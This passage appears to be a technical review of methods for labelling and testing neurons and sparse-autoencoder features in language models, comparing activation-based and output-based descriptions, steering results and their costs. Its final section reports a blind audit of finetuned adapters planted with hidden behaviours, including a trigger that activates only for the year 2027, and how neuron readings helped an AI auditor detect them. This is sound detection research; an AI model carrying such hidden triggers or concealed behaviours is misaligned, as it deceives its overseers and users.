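These swaps all test whether neurons carry information about the input. A neuron can fail them and still have a clear effect on the words the model writes, such as making a noun more likely after any year. In late layers, carrying information and affecting the output are harder to separate, because the swap takes place at the last token, where a neuron that directly promotes "Ottawa" could help produce the source prompt's answer. But even a successful swap doesn't show that increasing the neuron's activation would make the model write more about the concept in the neuron's label.

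### Scoring a feature by the text it produces

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how SAE features, rather than neurons, affect the output. It calls a feature an output feature if it causes some property of the model's output that is easy to explain in words.

Their example is feature 157 in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Turning it up makes the model write words to do with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its activation-based label had a detection score of 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. As with the "John" neuron, an accurate activation-based label would describe text that such words are likely to follow. To write that label, the explainer would have to predict the next words from the preceding text, as the subject model does. This could be too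 hard if the subject model is very capable, even though the feature's effect on the output might still be obvious.

To put a number on this, Paulo and colleagues compare text that the model writes with and without the intervention:

S = E[ log p(z | text with intervention) − log p(z | text without) ]

Here z is the description, and E is the average over prompts and generated texts. The scoring model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, reads a passage followed by "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and p is the probability it assigns to the description as the next words. If "reputation" has a probability of 2% after the altered text and 0.1% after the normal text, that pair of texts contributes log(0.02 / 0.001), or about 3. A score of zero means that the intervention makes the description no easier to guess.

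A strong enough push could make the model repeat one word, which would be very easy to describe. The researchers therefore adjusted the push on each feature until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount of KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They used prompts that naturally activate the feature, cut each prompt off at the first token where the feature activated, and had the model write up to eight more tokens.

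At layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which measure how well a label helps a model recognize the tokens on which a feature fires. Many features with poor activation-based labels had effects that were easy to describe. Intervention scores were higher in later layers. They were also clearly higher for real features than for features from a random SAE, and they clearly fell when descriptions were shuffled among features, which suggests that the score measures something real.

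However, the two scores belong to different descriptions, so this correlation isn't evidence that activation-based labels fail to predict effects. For the intervention score, Paulo and colleagues had an explainer write new descriptions from the tokens that became more likely when they turned the feature up. They didn't test whether the labels written from activations predicted the text produced by the intervention. Their result shows that a low activation-based score is a poor reason to give up on a feature, since its effect on the output may still be easy to describe. The correlation was also nearly absent in early layers, where few effects were easy to describe, and in the final layer, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

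### FADE and the labels people actually use

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, did put activation-based labels to this test. FADE (Feature Alignment to Description Evaluation) gives each label four scores. The first three compare it with activations:

- Clarity: a language model writes texts that fit the label. Do they activate the unit more than random texts do?
- Responsiveness: among natural texts, do those that fit the label activate the unit more than those that don't?
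- Purity: do the texts that activate the unit most strongly all fit the label?

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula, |2q − 1|, where q is the share of pairs in which the fitting text has the higher activation. The score is 0.8 whether q is 90% or 10%, so a neuron that represents a concept with low or negative activations can still score high.

Separate scores help show what is wrong with a label. One SAE feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt" and has the label "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high because the label is nearly correct, but its clarity is low because most new sentences about belts don't contain the expression.

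The fourth score, faithfulness, tests the effect on the output. Puri and colleagues take 50 random texts, have the subject model continue each for 30 tokens, and repeat this with the neuron's activation multiplied by −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 and 50. For an SAE feature, which is zero on most texts, they instead multiply the highest activation it reached in the dataset. A language model then judges which continuations express the labelled concept. If R₀ is the share that do when the factor is zero, and R_max is the highest share at any factor, then

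faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

For example, if 2% of continuations express the concept at a factor of zero and 10% do at the best factor, faithfulness is 0.08 / 0.98, or about 0.08. The score is 1 only if every continuation expresses the concept at the best factor.

The evaluation covered public labels from Neuronpedia and Transluce, along with labels written for the study from top-activating texts, on 1,000 random units from one layer at a time. Among Transluce's labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons, those with high simulation scores often had low purity. Keeping only the 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores slightly raised clarity and responsiveness but lowered purity. For example, neuron 5183 in layer 19 had a label about names like "Bryson" and "Brianna" and a simulation score of 0.77. Such names do activate it, but so do the word "is" in certain contexts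 and some patterns in code, so its purity was close to zero.

Faithfulness was low everywhere, averaging between 0.13 and 0.17 for SAE features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b, whether the labels came from Neuronpedia or from the researchers. The researchers' labels predicted activations much better than Neuronpedia's. On the smaller of the two SAEs, they raised clarity from 0.43 to 0.57 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69, but faithfulness was 0.17 for both sets. Giving the explainer more worked examples also improved the three activation-based scores but barely changed faithfulness. This is some of the best evidence that better activation-based labels don't necessarily predict a unit's effect better. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers tested faithfulness only on units with clarity and responsiveness of at least 0.5, so better labels also changed which units were tested.

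Puri and colleagues found that labels made from the output were more faithful than activation-based labels. Labels consisting of the top ten tokens of a feature's vocabulary projection scored 0.29 on faithfulness, compared with 0.21 for activation-based labels, but they had the lowest clarity of the four kinds of label tested.

For neurons in Gemma-2-2b, faithfulness was only 0.009 to 0.025, depending on the layer. This is about a tenth of the score for SAE features, but the scores don't directly compare their effects because the interventions weren't equally strong. On a random text, a neuron's activation might be 0.02, and multiplying it by 50 gives only 1. An SAE feature whose highest recorded activation is 40 gets pushed to 2,000. The low score for neurons may partly reflect how weak many of the interventions were.

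A user also can't tell from a high faithfulness score whether to multiply the neuron's activation by a positive or a negative factor. The formula keeps the best result from both, so a neuron that normally suppresses years could get a good score for the label "years" when the researchers reverse its activation. If reversing it doesn't produce years, the score will be zero even though the neuron affects them. The researchers acknowledge that the measure handles such inhibitory neurons badly, since a concept that is already rare in the output can hardly become rarer. They also didn't check whether the continuations were still grammatical or made sense.

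The strength of the intervention can change the result in other ways. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B labelled as the model's disclaimer that it is an AI. Without intervention, the disclaimer appeared in 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity. A moderate increase in the feature's activation made the model answer in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, and a strong increase removed the disclaimer completely. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, but intervening on a similar feature in Gemma-2-2b made that model switch cleanly to speaking as a collective "we". A single test near the normal activation could have confirmed a label that fails at higher activations.

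Some disagreements between these tests come from the wording of the labels. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues point out that the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark should count. They suggest writing labels in something more like a programming language. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes features in a structured language and scores the results with FADE's four measures. This could make labels clearer, but a precise description of when a feature fires still leaves out what it does to the output.

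### What each test can establish

| Test | Unit tested | Intervention | Success | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | Groups of GPT-2 XL neurons | Give them their activations from another prompt | The model gives the other prompt's answer | The neurons don't distinguish the two inputs, or carry too little to change the answer |
| Intervention score | Single SAE features in Gemma 2 9B | Push the feature up until the output has changed by a set amount | The description becomes easier to guess from the text | The effect is hard to put into words, or the explainer described it badly |
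| Faithfulness | Single neurons and SAE features | Multiply the activation by seven factors | More continuations express the labelled concept | The unit doesn't promote the concept, only suppresses it, or needed a stronger push |

The invented neuron that promotes "season" would fail the swap test with the label "years" and get a faithfulness score of about zero, because no factor makes it promote a year. A description based on its effect, such as "nouns like season and election", could get a high intervention score.

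## Input-side and output-side descriptions compared on the same features

Huang et al. and Puri et al. mostly tested labels written from activations. Gur-Arieh et al. wrote input-side and output-side descriptions for the same units and gave every description both an input test and an output test. They sampled 8,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer. The neurons scored much worse on the output test than most of the SAE features, which is easy to miss in the paper's general conclusions.

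### Writing the descriptions

GPT-4o mini wrote most of the descriptions. The methods differ in the evidence it received.

MaxAct describes a unit using the passages that most activate it, with the activation on each token. For SAE features, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used Neuronpedia's public labels. As a check, they regenerated the labels of 360 features per model, and the two versions did about equally well on the input test (46% and 48%). For the Llama neurons, they wrote MaxAct descriptions from Transluce's recorded activations. They also tested Transluce's own labels, which they called MaxAct++. Each of those labels was the one with the best simulation score among many candidates.

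VocabProj uses the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the vocabulary projection of the unit's output vector, which for an SAE feature is its decoder vector. The researchers told the explainer that the list might contain noise and asked it to find one specific theme. They also tried the SAE's encoder instead of its decoder, and the input embedding instead of the unembedding, but neither change helped overall.

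TokenChange requires running the model:

1. Take 32 random passages of 32 tokens from The Pile, a large text corpus, and record every vocabulary token's logit at every position.
2. Clamp the unit to a high value and run the same passages again.
3. For each vocabulary token, average the change in its logit over all 1,024 positions.
4. Give the explainer the 20 tokens at the top of the resulting list and the 20 at the bottom.

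TokenChange can detect effects that VocabProj misses because later layers can respond to the clamped unit. The J-lens can detect such effects too, but it uses a derivative rather than one large change in the unit's activation. Both methods average over contexts, so they can miss an effect that occurs only in certain ones.

The researchers combined the methods in three ways. In the "raw" version, the explainer receives the activating passages and the token lists together and writes one description of what triggers the unit and what it then does. The "concatenated" version joins the finished descriptions end to end. In the third version, a language model merges the finished descriptions into a summary, which did worse in every comparison.

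### The input test

Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five unrelated to the description. The researchers record the unit's highest activation in each sentence. The description passes if the average is higher for the first five than for the other five.

A description passes whether the two averages are 3.0 and 2.9 or 3.0 and 0. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that this yes-or-no threshold may oversimplify. The unrelated sentences also contain no near misses, so the description "animal" would pass for a unit that fires only on pets.

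The chance level depends on the unit. A meaningless description should pass about half the time on a neuron, because a neuron's activation is nearly always nonzero and either average could be higher. An SAE feature is zero on most text, and if it is zero on all ten sentences, the description fails because neither average is higher. For MLP SAE features in GPT-2 small, VocabProj descriptions passed only 6.3% of the time. An input score of 70% on neurons may therefore be less impressive than 50% on SAE features.

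### The output test

The researchers clamp the unit at every position while the model continues three short openings, such as "I think" and "The explanation is simple:", for up to 25 tokens. They repeat this with two other randomly chosen units. A judge model, again Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the description and the three sets of text, then chooses which set matches. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

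A clamping value that transforms the text for one unit may do nothing for another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore fixed the size of the effect, as Paulo and colleagues did for their intervention score. They adjusted each unit's activation until the KL divergence between the steered and ordinary next-token probabilities, averaged over the openings, reached 0.25, and then 0.5. For example, suppose steering makes one token more likely and leaves the others in their old proportions. A token that started at 5% would rise to about 26% at a KL divergence of 0.25 and to about 38% at 0.5.

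For each target they used one positive and one negative clamping value, so every set has 12 texts. One feature was described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". Clamping it to positive values produced texts about an opioid epidemic, a migration crisis and an invasion of worms in a barn, while negative values produced nothing related.

The researchers also tried targets of 0.5 and 1 on 800 Gemma features. The scores were similar, but the text was incoherent more often, and one continuation repeated almost nothing but the word "purchase".

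### Results by model and unit

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input score first and the output score second. The combined methods here use all three kinds of evidence. The 95% margins of error are 1 to 3 points.

| Unit | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | Combined, raw | Combined, concatenated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual SAE features | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
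| Gemma-2 2B, MLP SAE features | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual SAE features | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP SAE features | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 | 62.7 / 51.6 | 39.1 / 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual SAE features | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 42.4 / 46.9 |
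| GPT-2 small, MLP SAE features | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 | 50.2 / 37.1 | 24.4 / 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MLP neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that MaxAct does better on the input test and the output-side methods do better on the output test, regardless of model or unit. MaxAct does better on the input test in every row, often by a wide margin, but the evidence for the output-side methods is weaker. On the output test, the better of the two clearly beats MaxAct for both kinds of Gemma feature and for the Llama neurons, by 5 to 9 points. In the other four rows the difference is small or uncertain, and for residual features in Llama-3.1 8B, VocabProj does nearly 8 points worse than MaxAct. Evidently, an activation-based label can describe a feature's effect well in some SAEs.

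Combining the evidence worked well for SAE features. On residual features in Gemma, the concatenated description scored 10 points higher on the output test than the best single method. The raw combination also beat MaxAct on the *input* test by 5 to 16 points in all six SAE rows, even though it added only information about the output. The promoted tokens may help the explainer work out what the activating passages have in common, as "John" would for a neuron that fires on both scripture and hacking tools. The researchers offer a simpler explanation, that a longer description gives Gemini more chances to write a sentence containing at least one activating token.

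However, the explainer doesn't always use both kinds of evidence well. With only MaxAct's passages and VocabProj's tokens as input, its descriptions of the Llama neurons had an output score of 40.7%, compared with 45.8% from the tokens alone. Combining the evidence into one label seems to have lost some of the information from the tokens, so it's probably better to keep two separate descriptions for neurons.

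### The Llama neurons

Every output score for the neurons is between 36.9% and 45.8%, where guessing would give 33.3%. To get a feel for how little this is, suppose the judge always recognizes the right set for a share p of the neurons and guesses for the rest. Then

score = p + (1 − p) / 3

and p is about 5% for MaxAct and 19% for VocabProj. The same calculation gives 58% for MaxAct on residual SAE features in Llama-3.1 8B.

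Transluce's labels scored 89.8% on the input test, the best result of any method on these neurons. On the output test they scored 39.0%, which makes p about 9%. Choosing the best of many candidates raised the input score by 4 points over plain MaxAct. It raised the output score by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. So a label in Transluce's database usually fits what activates the neuron, at least roughly, but using it to identify text that the neuron has steered works only slightly better than guessing.

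This result strengthens the evidence from FADE, where neurons may have scored low on faithfulness partly because they were pushed too weakly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues pushed every unit until it had changed the next-token probabilities by a set amount, so weak pushes can't explain the low scores they found.

Changing the model's predictions by a large amount may require pushing a neuron's activation far outside its usual range. The researchers suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which could make their units harder to steer. In all three models, MLP SAE features scored lower than residual ones on the output test, which is consistent with this explanation.

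Another problem is that the researchers did not distinguish concepts that a unit promotes from concepts that it suppresses, even though half of the steered texts come from negative clamping values. VocabProj's token list covers both ends of the projection, so its descriptions may match text from either direction. A neuron that suppresses years could therefore pass with the label "years", as with FADE's faithfulness score. The input test, by contrast, mostly ignores the negative side of gated neurons, because it records only the highest activation in each sentence.

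The highest score a description could get is also unclear. Someone who had read all of a neuron's steered text might still write a description that the judge matched only half the time, in which case VocabProj's 45.8% would be close to the best possible. An estimate of the highest possible score would show whether the descriptions are poor or the neurons' effects are hard to put into words.

### Does the output test favor output-side descriptions?

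The output test favors TokenChange to some extent. TokenChange clamps a unit and lists the tokens that become more likely. The output test clamps the same unit, and a judge checks whether the steered text, which is full of those tokens, matches a description based on that list. The researchers told the judge to look for the description's literal words as well as its themes. MaxAct has a similar advantage on the input test.

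This objection matters little to someone who wants to steer a model, because they need a description that predicts steered text. It matters more for claims about what a unit normally does. The steered text begins from openings like "We", on which the unit might never fire, and the experiment clamps the unit at every position. A description could predict this text well and still describe poorly how the unit affects the sentences that normally activate it.

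The test is also fairly easy in one respect. *Circuit Insights* (2025) contrasts FADE's faithfulness score with tests like this one, in which the judge only has to tell steered text from controls, so a description only needs to fit better than the alternatives. "Health topics" could easily pass for the epidemics feature if the two random features were about, say, films and prices.

Two checks with human annotators, neither of which included neurons, make the results more credible. In the first, three graduate students did the judge's task on 100 SAE features. Gemini did better than the students, according to a statistical test for whether a model can replace human annotators. In the second, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features directly. They preferred MaxAct's descriptions for what activates a feature, VocabProj's for its effect, and the raw combination for both.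 VocabProj's lead on effects was smaller than Gur-Arieh and colleagues had expected, perhaps because people find it hard to notice subtle changes across a dozen texts.

The researchers call their output test fairly noisy and found that the output-side and combined descriptions depend on the wording of the explainer's prompt. Descriptions made from token lists also can't capture effects that don't translate naturally into words. An entropy neuron, which makes the model less confident without favoring any token, would probably score at chance on the output test even with a perfect description, because the steered text would have no theme for the judge to find.

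### Stronger explainers

GPT-4o mini was already a small model when it wrote these descriptions, so a better explainer might have extracted more information from the same passages. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to SAE features from two layers each of Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table averages the results over the six layers.

| Source of the descriptions | Input score | Output score |
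|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default (GPT-4o mini) | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| Activation Oracles | 49.7 | 60.2 |
| SAEExplainer | 73.5 | 67.1 |

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 added 13 points on the input test and 3 on the output test. FADE's results showed the same pattern. The explainer's ability seems to matter less here than the evidence it receives.

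In SAEExplainer, He and colleagues insert the feature's decoder vector into the residual stream of an explainer model, which describes the vector in words without reading any passages. They trained this model on Neuronpedia's labels and then on pairs of candidate descriptions, teaching it to prefer the one whose example sentences activated the feature more. This training didn't measure effects on the output, but SAEExplainer also had the best output score in five of the six layers. One possible reason is that the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the residual stream, so it gives the explainer direct information about the output side. Activation Oracles, an earlier method that also reads vectors, loosely fits this explanation, since it had the lowest input score in the table but an output score slightly above that of Neuronpedia's default.

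### Better output-side descriptions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found that TokenChange's descriptions could be much better. Their agent, DAFI, writes a description, tests it, gathers more evidence and tries again, for up to 10 rounds. It produces an input-side description, an output-side description and a "functional" description that connects the two. For example, a feature might fire on words about cats and promote affectionate words such as "cute".

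Their output score checks a description against changes in token logits:

output score = (increases that the description covers − decreases that it wrongly covers) / all increases

Suppose that amplifying the cat feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. "Affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 0.83. "Words for an animal's character" also covers "fierce", which subtracts a point, so it scores 0.67. Unlike the test with three sets of text, this score falls when a description of the words a feature promotes also covers words it suppresses.

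On 100 residual SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, TokenChange averaged 27.8% and DAFI averaged 66.7%. The comparison gives DAFI an advantage because its agent receives its own scores as feedback and keeps revising, while TokenChange has one attempt. DAFI also used about 758,000 tokens per feature, compared with fewer than 5,000 for TokenChange.

But part of the gain may come from better evidence. By default, DAFI intervenes in a context that activates the feature, at the token where the activation is highest. TokenChange uses random passages, most of which have nothing to do with the feature, so it may miss effects that depend on context.

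Liu and colleagues also made the input test harder by adding sentences that fall just outside the description and should not activate the feature. Neither they nor He and colleagues tested neurons, so we don't know whether a stronger explainer or an agent would do better than VocabProj on the Llama neurons.

### How the two descriptions relate

To see how often input-side and output-side descriptions differ, Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, half of them MLP features and half residual features. They considered only descriptions that passed both tests.

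| Relation | Share | What activates an example feature | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Horror, drama and fantasy stories | Horror, drama and suspense |
| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching in general |
| Different | 13% | Notable places, organizations and events | Self-reflection and purpose |

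In a composition, the two descriptions cover different aspects of the feature and make more sense together. The blog version of *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes one such feature, which fires most strongly on "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening", and promotes "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". It helps the model produce phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day". MaxAct's label, "political events and milestones", leaves out funerals and the feature's effect on the output.

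The feature for trade wars and bidding wars, which fires on business competition and promotes "war", has the same structure. Someone who used the label "business competition" and turned the feature up to get more financial writing would get "war" instead. Someone who used the label "war" to watch for violent text would get false alarms from financial news. Both labels are correct, but the first is suited to monitoring text and the second to steering the output.

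An abstraction is less likely to mislead. A user who knows that a feature fires on birds won't be surprised when it makes the model write about birdwatching.

These percentages cover only features for which both descriptions worked, so they don't show how often the two sides differ across all features. Some of the "different" cases may also be mistakes, since a wrong description passes the output test by chance a third of the time. In a similar analysis of features with reliable descriptions on both sides, Liu and colleagues found that the two meanings were not equivalent for 70.7% of them, compared with 59% in the hand analysis. The categories and samples differ, but in both studies most well-described features would need two descriptions.

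*Automating interpretability with agents*, which evaluated explanations of 50 features, found that some features reflect the model's next-token prediction more than its input. Pipelines that use only activations can't detect this. The paper also found that the labelling pipeline Delphi doesn't use the tokens a feature promotes.

### The cost of a description

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated that describing every MLP feature in Gemma-2 2B takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations with MaxAct on 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, 2.8 × 10¹⁴ with VocabProj and 9.9 × 10¹³ with TokenChange. VocabProj does take that little computation, because it needs only the weights.

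The figure for TokenChange seems to cover only a single feature. MaxAct can record every feature in one pass over its 3.2 million tokens, while TokenChange has to run its 1,024 tokens again for each feature it clamps. After about 3,100 features, TokenChange has processed as much text as MaxAct, and a single SAE in the study has 16,000 features or more. TokenChange therefore takes little compute to study a handful of units but a lot to label a whole model.

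### Reviving dead features

In some of the Gemma-2 SAEs, up to 29% of the features are "dead", meaning they never activate on the corpus, so MaxAct cannot describe them. Dead features still have decoder vectors, so VocabProj and TokenChange can describe them, and these descriptions can suggest text that might activate the features.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 dead features from Gemma-2 2B using their output-side descriptions. For each one, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the descriptions. They also made 1,450 sequences by randomly combining tokens from the VocabProj and TokenChange lists. They counted a feature as revived if any of these prompts activated it, and revived 62% of the residual features but only 9.1% of the MLP features.

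One revived feature, in layer 23, had the VocabProj description "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". A sentence about player agency and branching stories activated it. When the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about game balance, game updates and looking for people to play with.

Most revivals were less informative, because in 73% of them the successful prompt was just the marker that opens a text followed by one token from the lists. Only 12% came from a sentence that Gemini had written. A feature that responds to one isolated token isn't completely dead, but it may never matter in normal text. The study also lacked an obvious control, the same number of prompts made from random tokens. Without it, we can't tell how many features activated because of the output-side evidence and how many would have responded to some token eventually.

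A possible explanation for the gap between 62% and 9.1% is that a residual feature represents something already in the stream, so text containing the tokens it promotes has a good chance of activating it. An MLP feature represents part of what the layer adds, which may depend on different text. The input scores in the main experiment fit this explanation for Gemma, where VocabProj's descriptions predicted activations for 50.1% of residual features and 20.9% of MLP features. They don't fit it for Llama-3.1 8B, where the two figures were about the same.

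Liu and colleagues later used short prompts as a general way to find what activates a feature. They put each vocabulary token into a template as simple as the opening marker followed by that token, and recorded the feature's activation, rather than searching a corpus. The first descriptions written from this evidence scored 72.7% on their input test, compared with 82.1% for descriptions that started from Neuronpedia's passages. After DAFI revised both sets, the scores were 88.5% and 91.4%. The features tested were again residual features. A template with a single token also can't reveal a unit that responds only to a longer phrase.

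## Which neurons and features steer, and what a steering run can show

Someone who wants a model to write more about a topic will usually search a database of labels for a matching unit and amplify it. Most labels describe what activates a unit, not its effect on the output, so many units found this way do little when amplified. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured how much better steering works when features are chosen for their effect on the output. It used 100 randomly sampled residual-stream SAE features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B.

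### Input scores and output scores

Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens at the top of a feature's vocabulary projection. The input score compares these tokens with the ones that activate the feature:

input score = share of the feature's strongest tokens that are in its top 20

To find the strongest tokens, Arad and colleagues took up to 100 sentences that activate the feature and noted the token with the highest activation in each. If 82 of 100 such tokens are in the top 20, the input score is 0.82.

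For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplified the feature by 10 times the activation of whichever feature was most active on the prompt. They then found the top-20 token that the model now ranked highest as the next word:

P = (1 − r / V) × p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without

Here r is that token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The term in parentheses is very close to 1 for any token the model gives a high probability, so the output score is roughly the probability of the best token in the top 20. Computing the score takes only one run of the model, because P is close to zero on a neutral prompt before the feature is amplified.

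A feature can have a clear trigger and still get a low input score. The invented neuron that fires on years and promotes "season" would score zero, because no year is among the tokens it promotes most, even though "years" accurately describes when it fires.

In the first half of both models, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it is the other way round, and in between both scores are low. In a plot of one score against the other, most features lie close to an axis and only a few are high on both. These are some of the examples from the 2B model:

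| Layer | Top projected tokens | Input score | Output score | Text when amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | "primary" | 0.82 | 0.000005 | "school school school" |
| 22 | "hair" | 0 | 0.81 | "her hair a mess" |
| 3 | "have", "has" | 0.91 | 0.13 | "been" |
| 18 | "contact" | 0.87 | 0.22 | "lenses" |
| 20 | "mission" | 0.87 | 0.30 | "statement" |

The "primary" feature shows why a feature's input and output scores are rarely both high. It seems to encode that the current word is "primary", and later layers use that to predict the next word, often "school". The last three features score high on both, but they too mostly produce words that follow their top token, as "lenses" follows "contact". Arad and colleagues used a standard measure of how often two words occur together and found that features with high input scores tend to produce such companion words whatever their output scores. They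 suspect that features with two high scores are worse for steering than one would expect from their output scores alone.

### What filtering by output score gains

To test the output score, Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 sentence openings, generated up to 20 tokens per opening, and counted how many of those tokens were among the feature's top 20. The average count per text was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores above 0.9. Random subsets of features of the same size did no better than the full set. Some of the gain comes from the filter favoring late layers, where the average was about 0.8 before filtering, but filtering also helped within those layers.

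This test is somewhat circular, because the output score and the measure of success look for the same 20 tokens. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, is more independent. A language model judges whether the steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, from 0 to 2, and is zero if any of them is zero. SAE features had done badly on it. Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE test on the chat-tuned version of Gemma-2 9B with and without their filter:

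| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 (a weakly supervised steering method) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (finetuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

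The paper's headline gain of two to three times compares the filtered features with AxBench's published scores. But even before filtering, the rerun scored well above the published scores, possibly because it used different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Compared with the rerun, the filter improved the score by 86% in layer 20 and by 21% in layer 31. These are still large gains for a test that takes one run per feature. Most of the gain in layer 20 appeared only at the strictest threshold, 0.1.

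The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the other methods' averages include all concepts. In the sample across all layers, a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. A user who wants to steer toward a particular concept may find that its only feature was removed. Filtering doesn't produce a replacement, but the user at least learns that the feature failed the test before relying on it.

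Another approach is to choose the features whose activations correlate best with the desired behavior. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the top few by correlation was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. SAEs often split one concept among several features, and the paper found that features close to the direction a probe had learned for the behavior steered about equally well. Selecting by correlation alone can miss some of these features.

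Reading the top projected tokens isn't enough to tell which features steer, either. Work published in May 2026 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected 10 groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's response to a given prompt when its activation was multiplied by a negative number. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all had top tokens that could be related to blue, but one feature's activating passages and effects on later features were not specific to blue.

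### Neurons chosen by both sides

Shone and Dunlap first argued that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, then tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They chose neurons using both kinds of evidence, with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selecting them by their top-activating passages, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings. This approach needs neither training nor labelled examples, whereas probes, steering vectors and SAEs each need one or the other.

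The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors, when used as steering vectors, changed the model's behavior about as well as trained methods did.

It makes sense that neurons compare better with trained methods for steering than for detection. A detector has to respond to harmful text in all its forms, and one neuron's reading weights may match only some of them. For steering, one output vector that points in a suitable direction can be enough, and the model has about 460,000 output vectors to choose from. The steering result shows that useful vectors exist and that people can find them from descriptions of what activates a neuron and what it does to the output. It doesn't show that a typical neuron with a matching label would steer well, and Gur-Arieh and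 colleagues' results on Llama neurons suggest that it wouldn't.

Steering with an output vector also bypasses the gate, because the experimenter adds the vector whatever the context.

### Auditing finetuned models

Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons in finetuned models with the same neurons in the base model. They found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, so a description of a neuron in the base model can help explain what finetuning changed.

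A Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the results of a blind audit based on this idea. The test set was 68 LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behavior. Of these, 58 had a hidden behavior, such as believing a planted falsehood, and 10 were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor, without knowing what each model had been trained to do, and examined each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools:

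| Tools | Correct audits (of 174) |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

One model was trained to talk about Israeli cuisine only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behavior never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

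Steering along the changed directions had already brought the rate to 61%, so the neurons added the last 14 points. These rates cover only models that did have something hidden, so they don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly report something in a model that didn't. Claude Opus 5.5 was both the auditor and the judge, although as judge it had a description of each model's training.

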